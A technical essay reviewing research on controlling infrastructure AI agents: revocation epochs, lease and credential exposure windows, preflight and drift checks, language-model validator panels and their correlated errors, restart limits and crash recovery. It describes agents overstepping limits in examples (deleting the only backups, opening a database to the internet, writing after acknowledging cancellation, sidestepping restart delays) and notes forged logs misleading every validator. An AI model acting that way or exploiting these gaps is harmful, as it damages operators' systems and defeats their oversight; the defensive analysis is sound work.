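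These results confirm that PORTICO withdraws permissions correctly. They don't show how often an agent would misuse an old permission, because the tests prompted every attempt. A system that never withdraws permissions was bound to allow those attempts. The tests also covered coding tools, not cloud infrastructure.

PORTICO also hides withdrawn permissions from the model, but that seems to matter less than refusing their use. A third version kept a broad list of options visible and refused withdrawn permissions only when the agent tried to use them, and it also blocked all six of the live model's late actions. The agent made fewer forbidden proposals with PORTICO than with the broad list in one set of tests (67 versus 84), but more in another (48 versus 39).

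An agent may give a subagent part of its authority, but the subagent's lease shouldn't outlast the agent's. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines a subagent's authority as the unexpired permissions that every member of the chain above it holds. Suppose an operator's maintenance window closes at 18:00 and the agent's lease ends at 17:50. A subagent that asks for a 20-minute write lease at 17:40 gets only ten minutes. If the operator then closes the window early, the subagent loses its authority too, provided that the broker checks the whole chain at each write and not only when it issues the lease.

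### Revocation epochs and failing closed

When an agent misbehaves, an engineer needs to end its authority at once. The Sovereign Execution Broker (He and Yu) uses a shared counter called a revocation epoch for this. Each certificate contains the counter's value at signing, and the broker accepts the certificate only if that value is still current. An engineer can revoke every outstanding certificate by advancing the counter by one, so the issuer does not have to give every broker an up-to-date list of withdrawn approvals.

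This is fast, but advancing the counter to stop one faulty agent also invalidates every other agent's unused certificates, which then have to be reissued. A large company might prefer a separate counter for each team or task, so that stopping a database agent doesn't also halt a network repair.

If He and Yu's broker can't find out the counter's current value, it fails closed, meaning it assumes the counter has advanced and refuses the write. If it accepted the write, an attacker could cut the broker off from the revocation service and then use approvals that the company had withdrawn. However, a failure of the revocation service stops every agent's repairs, including any repair of the service itself, which then needs break-glass access.

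The broker polls for the current value every five seconds and caches it for up to five seconds. When He and Yu advanced the counter, the broker began rejecting the old certificates after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most. The average is about half the polling interval, as expected if revocations fall at random points within it.

### How much exposure remains

The 5.2-second delay measures only how long He and Yu's broker keeps accepting old certificates. The broker checks the epoch before it obtains a credential from AWS or Kubernetes, but the provider does not check the epoch and accepts the credential until it expires.

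In the worst case, the broker obtains a credential just before its remembered value runs out, and the credential then lasts for its full lifetime. The longest exposure after a revocation is therefore

E = c + v

where c is how long the broker remembers the status and v is the lifetime of the credential. The table uses the lifetimes in He and Yu's prototype.

| | Kubernetes | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered status (c) | 5 s | 5 s |
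| Credential lifetime (v) | 60 s | 900 s |
| Longest exposure (E) | 65 s | 905 s |
| Longest exposure if c were 1 s | 61 s | 901 s |

The measured maximum of 5.2 seconds adds 0.2 seconds to the five-second cases. On a Kubernetes cluster with a minimum token lifetime of ten minutes, the exposure would be 605 seconds. A credential the broker obtained before the revocation has less time left, on average half its lifetime if revocations happen at random times.

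The agent never receives the credential, so an agent that goes through the broker can start its last approved write about five seconds after the revocation. The 905-second exposure applies to somebody who has stolen the credential from the broker or its proxy.

Polling more often barely helps on AWS, because nearly all the exposure comes from the credential's lifetime. Making AWS refuse the credential would help more. Each session carries the certificate's identifier as a tag, so a company could add a rule that denies sessions tagged with a revoked certificate's identifier, though the rule would take time to spread through AWS.

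The same problem arises when a lease expires normally. If an agent has a 20-minute write lease on AWS and the broker obtains a credential in the last minute, the credential can outlast the lease by 14 minutes or more. To prevent this, the broker would have to stop obtaining credentials five minutes into the lease. With 60-second Kubernetes tokens, it could continue for 19 minutes. GitHub's tokens for automated applications last an hour, and Parkinson and colleagues note that enforcing a shorter lease there requires either actively revoking the token or using a proxy that holds it.

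### Work that outlives the credential

Work that an agent has started may continue after its credential expires or is revoked. Suppose that at 14:00 an engineer withdraws the authority of the agent that maintains the three-node service. The agent has already scheduled a job to drain node-2 at 02:00, started a subagent that obtained its own token, and requested a machine restart that AWS has queued. Revoking the agent's credential may stop none of these, because the job runs under its own account, the subagent's token expires separately, and AWS has already authorized the restart.

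Zhu and Wang set out what an engineer would need to know before declaring an agent's authority gone in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (September 2026). Confirmation that a task was cancelled isn't enough, because the common agent protocols treat cancellation as a request that the remote system tries to honour. The agent's jobs may continue after its process has exited. Revoking a token doesn't necessarily revoke the tokens the agent derived from it.

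They call the state that the engineer wants root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant of authority, and the system is quiescent for that root when nothing can use the grant to make another protected change. To reach this state, the company follows these steps:

1. It retires the grant by advancing its epoch in a permanent record. From then on, nobody can use the grant to issue or extend authority.
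2. It finds all the jobs, tokens, messages and subagents that currently depend on the grant.
3. It installs a fence at every target, which makes the target refuse any new write under the old epoch.
4. It accounts for every write that a target accepted before its fence was in place.
5. It matches every message sent between systems with a record that the receiver accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
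6. It declares the grant quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate.

After a revocation, the fences block old requests the way a new leaseholder's number does in the paused-agent example, except that the company raises the minimum directly instead of waiting for a new holder. They also stop the scheduled drain, because the job's 02:00 request carries the old epoch and the target refuses it.

Matching the messages prevents work from being treated as finished while a message is still in transit. One system may report that it has no work left just after sending a message, and another may report the same just before receiving it. Both reports are true, but the message can still cause a change.

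A job may depend on more than one grant. If one of two grants is withdrawn and the other is enough to justify the job, Zhu and Wang let it continue, but only after the system formally reassigns it to the remaining grant. If the job needed both, it has to stop. This rule avoids halting another team's work along with the faulty agent's.

Zhu and Wang tested the idea with a program that scheduled a change, acknowledged a request to cancel, and then attempted the change anyway. With cancellation alone, the simulated target accepted the late change in both cases. It also accepted the change when the researchers retired the grant but installed no fence. When they retired the grant and installed a fence, the target rejected the change in both cases. It also rejected the change after a restart and when a process with outdated information attempted it.

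All 17 test cases ended as the researchers had specified in advance, and a separate checking program produced the same results. The tests show that the fence is what stops a late write, but they ran locally with no real cloud provider, so they don't show that a company could install a fence at AWS. Installing one would require a target that can list its pending work and refuse requests from an old epoch. If a target can do neither, the correct verdict is "indeterminate", and Zhu and Wang don't allow a timeout to change that verdict to success.

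Companies can avoid much of this work by giving scheduled jobs and subagents no credentials of their own. The 02:00 job would then have to request permission from the broker when it fired, and the broker would detect that the epoch had advanced. The queued restart would still happen, since AWS accepted it before the revocation. A quiescent grant can cause no further changes, but its earlier changes may still be in place.

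### Long repairs and renewal

Short leases can interrupt a repair. If restoring a large database takes three hours, an agent with 20-minute write leases needs eight renewals. If one fails, the database may be left partly restored, which could be worse than never starting.

In Santos-Grueiro's 42 supplementary runs on public software projects, agents finished 31 tasks when PORTICO withdrew permissions at the end of each subtask, and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. He attributes the gap to permissions that ended too soon, the lack of a trusted way to renew them, and models that did not request new ones. He argues that an unfinished task is at least visible, unlike leftover authority. This argument works well for unreleased code but less well for a live database.

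The simplest form of renewal is automatic. In Third Bit's *Distributed Lock Manager*, a programming tutorial, a client keeps its lease by renewing it periodically, and loses the lease if it crashes or gets cut off from the network. This suits long repairs because the lease can be short while the work continues for hours. But periodic renewal shows only that the agent is still running, so an agent stuck in a restart loop would renew its lease indefinitely.

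To extend a lease, Santos-Grueiro instead requires a new trusted event, such as the start of the next phase or a person's approval. During a restore, the broker could extend the lease each time the database reported that another part was complete. An agent that made no progress would lose its authority when the lease expired. This works if the repair has stages that software can check, but a search for an unknown fault may not have them.

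Under Parkinson and colleagues' scheme, an agent can keep requesting new leases until one requires more than its remaining budget, and its owner then decides whether to allow more. If each renewal counted as a new request, an agent with their example settings, a full starting budget, and both read and write access would need its owner's decision after about an hour, and the owner would get one question instead of eight. However, the issuer withdraws all the extra authority if the budget reaches zero, so an owner who responds slowly could still cause the interruption that renewal was meant to prevent.

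*Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*, by Yin, Alvisi and colleagues, suggests another possibility. It describes volume leases, a later refinement of file leases in which a client needs both a long lease on a file and a short lease on the group of files that contains it. Renewing the one short lease keeps all the long ones usable, which reduced the messages at servers by as much as 40% in the paper's simulations of web traffic. For a three-hour restore, an engineer could approve three-hour leases on the named resources, valid only while the task also held a one-minute lease. Software would renew the short lease as long as the restore progressed, and an engineer could stop the whole restore by refusing the next renewal.

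A broker can also avoid some interruptions by checking the time left on the lease before each step. If draining node-1, installing the kernel and reopening the node takes 15 minutes and only eight minutes remain, the broker should not start the drain until someone extends the lease.

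## Checks made just before a write

A valid approval token and an unexpired lease show that an agent is allowed to make a write, but not that the write is still safe. A preflight check tests the write against policy and live state just before the write runs, so the check should stop an approved drain of node-1 if node-2 has since failed. But engineers use the word "preflight" for at least five different checks, and only one compares the live system with its state at approval.

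### Five checks called "preflight"

| Check | What it runs | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and schema | A parser compares the request with the fields and types that the API accepts. | A misspelled field, or text in place of a number | A well-formed request for the wrong target |
| Policy | A rule engine compares the request with the company's written rules. | A firewall rule that opens remote login to the internet | Harm that no rule describes |
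| Dry run | The tool or the API processes the request but stops before making the change. | A conflict with existing settings | Anything that happens only once the change is in force |
| Simulation on a copy | The team makes the real change on a staging system or a restored backup. | A program that crashes under the new setting | Faults that depend on live traffic or full-sized data |
| Comparison with live state | Software compares chosen fields with their values at approval. | A node or subnet that has disappeared since then | A change in a field that nobody chose, or one that comes after the reading |

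Engineers often write the rules for a policy check as code, so that they can review and test them like any other program. Open Policy Agent, a widely used rule engine, takes a request and returns whether the rules permit it. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) tested it on invented infrastructure changes, using seven kinds of rule, such as a ban on dropping a database table without naming a backup. The rules let through 34.7% of the unsafe changes and refused 2.1% of the safe ones.

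One of their examples shows how a harmful command can comply with every rule. An agent that needs disk space finds a directory called /backups/active/. It takes "active" to mean backups still in progress and deletes the contents, which are the only backups the team could use to restore the database. The agent has permission to run the command, and the command matches an approved pattern.

The 34.7% figure applies to seven kinds of rule that used only the request and its metadata. A company with more rules, or one that also fed live data to the engine, should do better, but someone would still have to foresee each harm to write a rule against it.

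A simulation can catch harm that nobody foresaw because it runs the change on a copy of production. But the result may not match what happens in production. A change that rewrites a database table might take a second on a copy with 10,000 rows and lock the live table for an hour. Simulation is also usually the slowest of the five checks, so production has more time to change before the write.

### What a Terraform plan covers

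The `terraform plan` command works out what Terraform would do, without doing it:

1. Terraform reads the configuration files.
2. It asks the cloud provider for the current settings of every resource in its records.
3. It compares those settings with the files.
4. It lists the resources it would create, update in place, destroy, or destroy and recreate.

Checking the Terraform plan before applying it catches some serious mistakes. For example, an engineer who edits one line of a database's definition may not know that the provider can't change that setting on a running database. The plan shows that Terraform would destroy the database and create an empty one.

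Terraform doesn't send the provider write requests during planning, so the provider may still refuse them later for lack of permission or quota. Some values, such as the address of a machine that doesn't exist yet, appear only as "known after apply". The plan also covers only the resources in Terraform's records, so it can't show that a program elsewhere depends on a setting that is about to change.

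An accurate plan can also lead to harm. In another example from He and Yu, an agent has to fix a database connection timeout. It guesses that a firewall is blocking the traffic and writes a Terraform change that opens the database to the whole internet. The plan would accurately list one resource to update and none to destroy, so a pipeline that stops only for deletions would let the change through.

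A policy engine could catch this change with a rule against public access to databases, which needs no information about the incident. He and Yu are therefore too pessimistic when they argue that the engine would miss the change too because it has no information about the incident. The rule does need careful writing, because the agent's change selects all protocols and sets both ends of the port range to 0, which AWS treats as every port. A rule that tests whether port 22 lies between the two ends would pass the change, since 22 is outside a range of 0 to 0.

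### What a Kubernetes server-side dry run covers

A client-side dry run only builds the request on the engineer's machine. In a server-side dry run, the machine sends the request to the cluster with a flag that means "don't save this". The cluster's API server checks the caller's identity and permissions, fills in default values, runs the admission webhooks, validates the result, and returns the object it would have stored. If a webhook might itself change something during a dry run, the API server refuses the request.

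A server-side dry run tests more than syntax. The API server rejects a change if, for example, it sets a program's memory limit below the amount the program has reserved, or if it breaks the company's own admission rules. But the API server doesn't store the change, so Kubernetes starts no new pods and the dry run can't show how the program behaves under the new setting.

Suppose an agent notices at night that a shop's checkout program is using little memory, and lowers the limit from 1 GiB to 512 MiB. The dry run succeeds. When the agent makes the real change, Kubernetes starts new pods, which use 300 MiB and pass their health checks, and then removes the old ones. At noon, customer traffic pushes each pod's memory use towards 700 MiB. The pods exceed their limit and crash, so customers can't pay. Only a simulation with midday traffic would have had a good chance of catching this.

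### The gap between check and use

A check describes the system at one moment, and the system can change before the write. Security researchers call the resulting failure a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that software often makes this mistake with permissions, files, web pages and tool descriptions, checking them once and then trusting them indefinitely.

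Agents widen the gap because they may read a value, reason about it for minutes, wait hours for approval, and then act on the value they first read. Instructions to the agent help only a little. Rashidi describes a 66-task benchmark on which researchers cut the rate of such flaws from 12% to 8% by rewriting prompts, monitoring the state of the system, and merging separate tools so that less could change between their calls. The remaining flaws are a good reason to have the broker or the target repeat the check.

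### Measuring drift

Drift is change in the target between approval and execution. (Terraform users also use the word for live settings that no longer match the files.) The Sovereign Execution Broker, which repeats the comparison before it obtains a credential, accepts a write only if

d(π(E), π(S)) ≤ ε

where E is the state recorded at approval, S is the live state, π picks out the relevant fields, d measures the distance between the two sets of values, and ε is the tolerance. He and Yu leave the choice of fields, distance and tolerance to each company.

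In their firewall example, the agent has approval to open port 443 to the subnet 10.0.0.0/16, but the network team decommissions the subnet before the agent acts. The values below are illustrative.

| Field | At approval | Just before the write |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the subnet | In use | Decommissioned |
| Firewall's existing rules | Four rules | The same four rules |
| Network that contains the firewall | Production | Production |
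| Firewall's description | "Web" | "Web servers" |

Let the distance be the number of chosen fields whose values differ. The outcome then depends on what the company chose:

| Fields compared | Tolerance | Distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnet, rules, network | 0 | 1 | The broker refuses the write. |
| Rules, network | 0 | 0 | The broker opens the port. |
| Subnet, rules, network | 1 | 1 | The broker opens the port. |
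| All four | 0 | 2 | The broker refuses the write, but a new description alone would also make it refuse. |

The second row compares the wrong fields and the third has too loose a tolerance. Either mistake would be easy to miss because no machine uses those addresses at first. If the network team later gives that address range to contractors, their machines can reach the service.

It is easy to check the wrong fields, because the obvious place to look is the resource that the write changes. He and Yu write that their broker calls DescribeSecurityGroups to verify the state of the subnet, but this AWS call returns a firewall's rules, description and tags, not the subnet's status. Although the broker rejected every test request in which the subnet had drifted, a team that copies the design should still add a call that reads the subnet itself.

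Strict matching causes unnecessary refusals. With a tolerance of zero, the broker refused 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload where background edits, such as new descriptions or tags, counted as drift. Ignoring all tags would be too lenient, since a tag changed from "test" to "production" may move the write into a different approval tier.

Limiting how far a quantity may differ from its value at approval works poorly. Suppose the approval to drain node-1 recorded three healthy nodes, and the company allows a difference of one. If node-2 fails, the drain goes ahead and leaves one healthy node. A tolerance of zero prevents this, but it also blocks the drain if somebody adds a fourth node, even though the extra node makes the drain safer. Stating the condition directly, as "at least three healthy nodes before the drain", would be better.

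Even a well-chosen comparison can use old data, because cloud providers take time to spread a change through their own systems. He and Yu acknowledge that the broker may read a value from before the change.

### Three levels of guard

A target guard is a condition that must hold for the target to accept the change. In KedgeFlow, He and Yu sort guards by when the check takes place:

- **Level A:** the target checks the condition and makes the change in one atomic step.
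- **Level B:** software checks the condition just before sending the request, so the system can still change in between.
- **Level C:** software observes the effect after the target has accepted the request.

Kubernetes can provide level A through resource versions. Every object has a version that changes whenever the object does. Draining node-1 begins with an update that closes the node to new work, and the agent can include the version from the approval, 8841, in that request. The API server saves the update only if the stored version is still 8841. Otherwise, it returns a conflict and leaves the node unchanged.

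This guard is a drift test that refuses the write if any field of one object has changed. A routine status report from node-1 can therefore cause a refusal, but the failure of node-2 can't, because node-2 is a separate object. The guard also covers only the update that closes the node. The evictions that follow are separate requests and need their own checks. He and Yu therefore assign a level to each action rather than to a whole product. Level A also requires every client that can change the resource to use the guard, but Kubernetes accepts many updates that don't include a version. KedgeFlow's own version check ran only against a mock target, so its tests don't show how the guard performs on a real cluster.

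The AWS firewall change gets level B because the request to add a rule has no field for an expected version. After the drift check, the broker reserves the nonce and obtains a credential, which together take about 50 milliseconds. If other people change the relevant settings once a day at random times, the chance of a change during those 50 milliseconds is about one in 1.7 million, compared with about one in 24 during an hour's wait for approval. Level B removes nearly all the risk from unrelated changes. It is much weaker when two agents respond to the same alert, because both may check and then write within the same second. Preventing that requires a shared capacity limit.

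A queued AWS reboot is an example of level C. Once AWS accepts the request, software can only check whether the machine comes back. That check may be enough if the machine is one of several healthy copies, but it can't prevent harm if the machine is the only copy.

A target guard also doesn't check much of what the approver relied on. The policy may have changed, or a log entry behind the diagnosis may have turned out to be wrong. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes checking data, evidence, policy and authority together in the transaction that makes the change. The prototype prevented every injected anomaly and added 3.22 milliseconds on average. This approach suits a company's own database better than an AWS firewall, because ordinary AWS API calls can't take part in the company's transactions.

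### The Sovereign Assurance Boundary

*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, June 2026) describes the admission service behind the Sovereign Execution Broker's certificates. The design combines several of the checks above, as its treatment of a firewall change shows.

Software turns the agent's proposal into a fixed record, called the contract. For example, a contract might list a change (add an inbound rule for port 443 to the firewall sg-01) and how to undo it (delete the rule). The software rejects any proposal that doesn't fit the schema.

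A collector gathers the measurements that show high latency, the firewall's current settings and the incident ticket. The service hashes this evidence so that nobody can swap it later. A hash can't show that a measurement was right, and He and Yu accept that a compromised monitoring system could sign false data.

The service scores each write by adding up weighted values for blast radius, extra privilege, data sensitivity, irreversibility and uncertainty, and the total determines which checks the write needs. Restarting a program that stores no data needs only a policy check. A rollback also needs validators, and the firewall change, which scores 8.5, needs validators and human signatures. The service prohibits some writes outright, such as deleting audit logs.

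In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu score a change by the highest of its several risks, so a deletion that nobody can undo scores high even if it affects a single machine. Adding the risk scores would let four low ones hide a high one.

The validators are separate programs that each receive the contract and the evidence and sign a vote. They hold no production credentials. A validator with a security role can veto the write.

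If every required check passes, the service signs a certificate containing the contract, the evidence hash, the score, the votes and the human signatures. The certificate also includes the expiry time, policy version and revocation epoch, which the broker checks later.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 contracts that three engineers had labelled. They ran the whole set five times on one workstation with simulated targets.

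| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time for a policy check alone | 1.84 ms |
| Median time with three validators | 185 ms |
| Agreement with the engineers on which checks a write needs | 96.8% |
| Unsafe admissions | 0.4% |
| Reduction in human approvals, compared with asking a person every time | 68.2% |

The 96.8% agreement means the service chose the wrong checks for about 16 of the 500 contracts. The paper doesn't report how many of those 16 got checks that were too weak, the more dangerous mistake. It also doesn't state whether the 0.4% is a share of all attempts or only of the unsafe ones. If it is a share of all attempts and few contracts were unsafe, the service may have missed a much larger fraction of the dangerous writes.

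The 185 milliseconds is also hard to reconcile with *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, where panels of language models had median times of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds. The validators in the faster test may have been much simpler programs, so its results are weak evidence of how well language models judge a write.

### Language models as validators

*Semantic Quorum Assurance*, by He and Yu, offers better evidence on that question. It used panels of two, four or seven models, with larger panels for riskier changes. Each model had a role, such as security auditor or database administrator. The panels judged invented changes to Kubernetes, databases and access rules.

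| Who judged the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent, reviewing itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel using one model throughout | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A panel of different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3% rate equals about two approvals in 600 trials, far better than the alternatives. But He and Yu tuned the panels on scenarios from the same templates as the test, so a real change unlike any template could be harder to judge. The one-model panel also used a compact model, which probably explains part of its poor result.

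A panel's votes are separate pieces of evidence only if its members make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far this holds for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three leading models from different companies. Each model had to pick the better of two answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

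n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which here gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. All three models made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

Choosing models from different companies may reduce shared errors less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but also among models that were individually accurate. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from one company. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. These tests didn't involve infrastructure, where errors could be more or less correlated.

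To limit shared errors, He and Yu's selection rule caps the correlation between any two validators, with a lower cap for riskier changes. If no suitable panel exists, the rule refuses or escalates the change. Their panels also included both large and small models. In a stress test, the share of unsafe changes approved rose from 0.1% with independent errors to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5, 2.6% at 0.75, and 8.4% with fully correlated errors. He and Yu acknowledge that validators with a shared bias from training may all miss a new kind of mistake.

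The cap is only as reliable as the correlation estimate it is based on. He and Yu estimated the correlation from 100 scenarios, of which 30 were unsafe. A validator that misses a tenth of unsafe changes would miss about three of those 30, too few to show reliably whether another validator misses the same ones. A company would need many more examples from its own systems, and new ones whenever a model changes.

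A mistake shared by the models on a panel matters more when no person has to approve the change. A firewall change still needs human signatures, so the panel's mistaken approval isn't enough to open the port. The Sovereign Assurance Boundary requires no human approval for a rollback or an autoscaling change, so the same mistake goes straight to production. Until a company has measured how accurately its panel judges the company's own changes, it would be safer to let the models block a write or send it to a person, without letting their approval replace a person's.

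Hostile text could also make every validator fail at once. A forged log entry that misleads the agent may become part of the evidence that every validator reads. He and Yu answer that one compromised validator can't approve a change alone, but that doesn't help if the same entry misleads them all. He and Yu report no test of this attack. Removing logs and tickets from the evidence would give attackers fewer places to hide instructions, but the validators would lose the context that fixed rules lack.

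## Limits on restarts and retries

A preflight check evaluates one write at a time. If an agent restarts a web service ten times in ten minutes, every restart may pass because enough copies are healthy each time and the policy allows restarts. The harm comes from the repetition, so something outside the agent has to count the restarts.

### How repetition makes a small fault worse

An agent may repeat an action by restarting a service, resending a failed request, or resuming an old task after its own process crashes.

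Suppose a shop's slow database causes its web service to fail health checks. The agent restarts the web service. The new copies have empty caches, so they send more queries to the database and slow it further. The health checks fail again, the agent restarts the service again, and customers who could use the shop slowly now can't use it at all.

Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. If the agent's tool, the broker and the cloud library each try up to four times, one request from the agent can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to an API that may have failed because it was overloaded. In the review *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) notes that unrestricted retries add load just when capacity has fallen.

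Resumption goes wrong when the agent's process stops after making a change but before recording it. The agent's notes show the step as unfinished, so it makes the change again. A model may also answer the same prompt differently the second time, so the resumed agent could choose a different repair and apply it on top of the first.

### Restart limits and what they permit

In the programming language Erlang, processes called supervisors restart other processes that crash. An engineer sets the maximum number of restarts allowed within a given period. If another restart would exceed that limit, the supervisor stops everything below it and then itself, and the supervisor above it must then handle the failure. The default limit is one restart in five seconds.

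Kubernetes keeps restarting a crashing program indefinitely, but waits longer each time. Under its long-standing defaults, it restarts the program immediately after the first crash, then after 10 seconds, 20, 40 and so on, up to a maximum delay of 300 seconds. The delay resets once the program has run for ten minutes without problems.

The table counts restarts in the ten minutes after the first crash, for a program that starts instantly.

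| Limit | Program crashes immediately | Program crashes 30 seconds after each start |
|---|---|---|
| Erlang, 1 restart in 5 seconds | 1, then stops | 20 |
| Erlang, 3 restarts in 60 seconds | 3, then stops | 20 |
| Erlang, 3 restarts in 10 minutes | 3, then stops | 3, then stops |
| Kubernetes, delays of 10 to 300 seconds | 6 | 6 |

A program that crashes every 30 seconds never exceeds a limit of one restart in five seconds, so it can restart forever. The period for counting restarts has to be several times longer than the fault takes to return.

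A Kubernetes disruption budget limits how many pods can be out of service at once, but not how often an agent can evict them. With three pods and a minimum of two available, an agent can evict one, wait until its replacement is ready, and then evict the next. This allows ten evictions in ten minutes if each replacement takes a minute, or 30 if each takes 20 seconds.

Engineers designed these limits for crashes and maintenance, and an agent can bypass them unintentionally. Kubernetes tracks the growing delay between restarts separately for each pod, so if an agent deletes a crashing pod, the replacement starts with no delay. A rolling restart follows the workload's own settings and is not limited by the disruption budget.

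The broker therefore needs a restart limit of its own, for example two restarts per service in 30 minutes, after which a person has to approve the next one. The broker should count restarts by target, across all agents and methods. If it counted by agent, each new session or subagent would start from zero. A second limit should cover the whole incident, because an agent that has used up the restarts allowed for the web service may move on to the cache and then the load balancer. The broker should store the counts in the same durable record as the used approvals so that a crash doesn't reset them.

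### Backoff and circuit breakers

Software should retry only after errors that time could fix, such as an overloaded API, and not after a refused permission. It should also back off, which means waiting longer after each failure. If a hundred agents lose their connection at the same moment and all wait exactly two seconds, they will all return at once. Adding a random delay, called jitter, to each wait spreads them out. Only one layer should retry, which reduces the 64 calls in the earlier example to four.

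Backoff slows down only one caller, whereas a circuit breaker also stops other callers from making the same failing request. The breaker counts failures for a target and, after a set number, blocks further requests without sending them. After a pause, it lets one trial request through. If the trial succeeds, the breaker returns to normal. Otherwise, it waits again.

If agents call an API that is down once a second, they make 600 calls in ten minutes. A circuit breaker that opens after five failures and then allows one trial call a minute reduces this to 14 calls, five that open the breaker and nine trials.

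The breaker belongs in the broker for the same reason the restart budget does. An agent that gets errors from its drain tool may try the same change through another tool, and a breaker inside the first tool wouldn't count that attempt.

### Two valid approvals and one remaining node

Counting repeats doesn't help when two agents each act once. The three-node service needs two nodes. Agent A has approval to drain node-1 for a new kernel, and agent B has approval to drain node-2 because of a failing disk. At 14:00 both agents present their tokens. Their brokers claim the tokens, check the live system, and find three healthy nodes. Both drains begin, and a few minutes later node-3 is carrying all the traffic.

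Single-use tokens don't prevent this, because A and B have separate allowances. The preflight condition suggested earlier, which requires at least three healthy nodes before a drain, doesn't prevent it either, because the brokers checked before either drain had started.

The agents are competing for spare capacity, so the brokers need a shared record of it:

spare = healthy nodes that nobody has reserved − nodes required

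With three healthy nodes and two required, the spare is 1. The drains then go as follows:

1. A's broker reserves node-1 and claims A's allowance in one atomic step. The spare falls to 0.
2. B's broker tries to do the same for node-2. The step fails because no capacity is left, and B's allowance stays unclaimed.
3. A drains node-1, waits for the operator to install the kernel, and reopens the node.
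4. Monitoring confirms that node-1 is healthy and carrying traffic, and the broker releases the reservation.
5. B tries again, if its approval is still valid.

Reserving and claiming in the same step matters because B would otherwise use up its approval on a drain that never happened.

A reservation shouldn't expire on a timer as a lease does. Even if A's broker never receives a response from Kubernetes, node-1 may well be out of service. He and Yu warn against assuming that an unconfirmed change didn't happen and releasing the capacity reserved for it. The drawback is that one stuck drain can block all the others until somebody finds out what happened to node-1.

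A reservation also binds only those who use it. Node-2 can still fail, and an engineer can still take a node out of service by hand. He and Yu therefore also require the target to check availability in the same atomic step as the change. A Kubernetes disruption budget comes close to this, though it protects a service's pods rather than the nodes themselves. The API server lowers a shared count of permitted disruptions before it evicts a pod, so two simultaneous evictions can't both use the last one.

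Reservations also require knowing which actions compete. KedgeFlow's description of each tool includes a "conflict domain", the resources over which the tool's actions may interfere with other actions. KedgeFlow doesn't implement or test reservations based on these domains, and if an engineer defined a domain too narrowly, conflicting writes would get through.

### Five places where a crash leaves doubt

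A write has an unknown outcome when its response is lost and nobody yet knows whether it took effect. He and Yu list five intervals in which a crash of KedgeFlow's broker leaves a gap in the record. For a drain of node-1, they look like this:

| When the broker crashes | What the shared record shows | What has happened to node-1 |
|---|---|---|
| After claiming the allowance, before getting a credential | Claimed, not sent | Nothing |
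| After getting the credential, before authorizing the request | Claimed, not sent | Nothing, but an unused credential exists |
| After authorizing the request, before reaching Kubernetes | Authorized | Nothing |
| After reaching Kubernetes, before seeing a valid result | Authorized | Nothing, a partial drain, or a full one |
| After seeing the result, before saving it | Authorized | Whatever the lost result reported |

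The record has only two values for these five situations, so an engineer who reads "authorized" can't tell an untouched node from a drained one. Even "claimed, not sent" doesn't rule out a later change, because a broker that seems dead may only be paused and could still send the request when it resumes.

He and Yu derive six rules for recovery:

1. Never return a used allowance automatically.
2. Keep the identity of each attempt through crashes and restarts.
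3. Distinguish "the broker did not send it" from "it had no effect".
4. Accept that a write took effect only on authenticated evidence from the target.
5. Allow for late effects before issuing a new approval or trying to offset the change.
6. Do not blindly retry an operation whose repetition could have a further effect.

The limits are strict largely because of the rule about late effects. AWS, for example, queues reboot requests instead of carrying them out immediately. Suppose an agent asks it to reboot a machine and the response gets lost. A minute later the agent finds that the machine hasn't rebooted and wrongly concludes that the request failed. If the broker let the agent reuse the approval, the agent would send a second request, and the machine might reboot twice, the second time while its database was still recovering from the first.

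KedgeFlow never restores a used allowance, but the earlier Sovereign Execution Broker (He and Yu) can retry if it proves that no change was attempted. Three kinds of proof are accepted: a durable record from before the call, evidence from the target, or a token that lets the target recognize repeated requests. The record from before the call is the weakest, since a paused broker may still act on it. Under KedgeFlow's stricter rule, a retry needs another approval, which seems a small burden for a write that already needed one.

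He and Yu found the five intervals by reading their code and didn't run crash tests. KedgeFlow doesn't yet recover fully from crashes. They did test a lost response, using a mock target that made the change once and then returned an error. The broker recorded the outcome as unknown and rejected the agent's next call, even though it used a new request identifier.

### Idempotency keys, status queries and people

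If it is unclear whether a write succeeded, the simplest way to resolve this is to make the write safe to repeat. The broker sends an identifier, called an idempotency key, with the write. The target stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result without repeating the change.

Jarmak recommends one idempotency key per logical step, which every retry of that step reuses. If each attempt had a new key, the target would treat a retry as new work. If one key covered everything a user does, the target would merge two different changes into one. The target must claim the key atomically before it acts, as a broker does with a nonce, and keep the record for as long as a late copy of the request might arrive. Deleting the record sooner would make a duplicate possible again.

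A resumed agent might send a different request under an old idempotency key because the model chose a different action after the restart. The target or broker should refuse that request. Returning the stored result would wrongly indicate that the new change had been made.

Many production APIs accept no such key, including the AWS call for rebooting machines. The broker then has to query the target, and the result can be ambiguous. For example, if node-1 is closed to new work, either the broker's drain or an operator may have closed it. KedgeFlow accepts an observation as proof only if it includes the attempt, the allowance, the approval and a reference from the target. For a drain, the broker could partly meet this requirement by labeling the node with the attempt's identifier in the same request that closes it.

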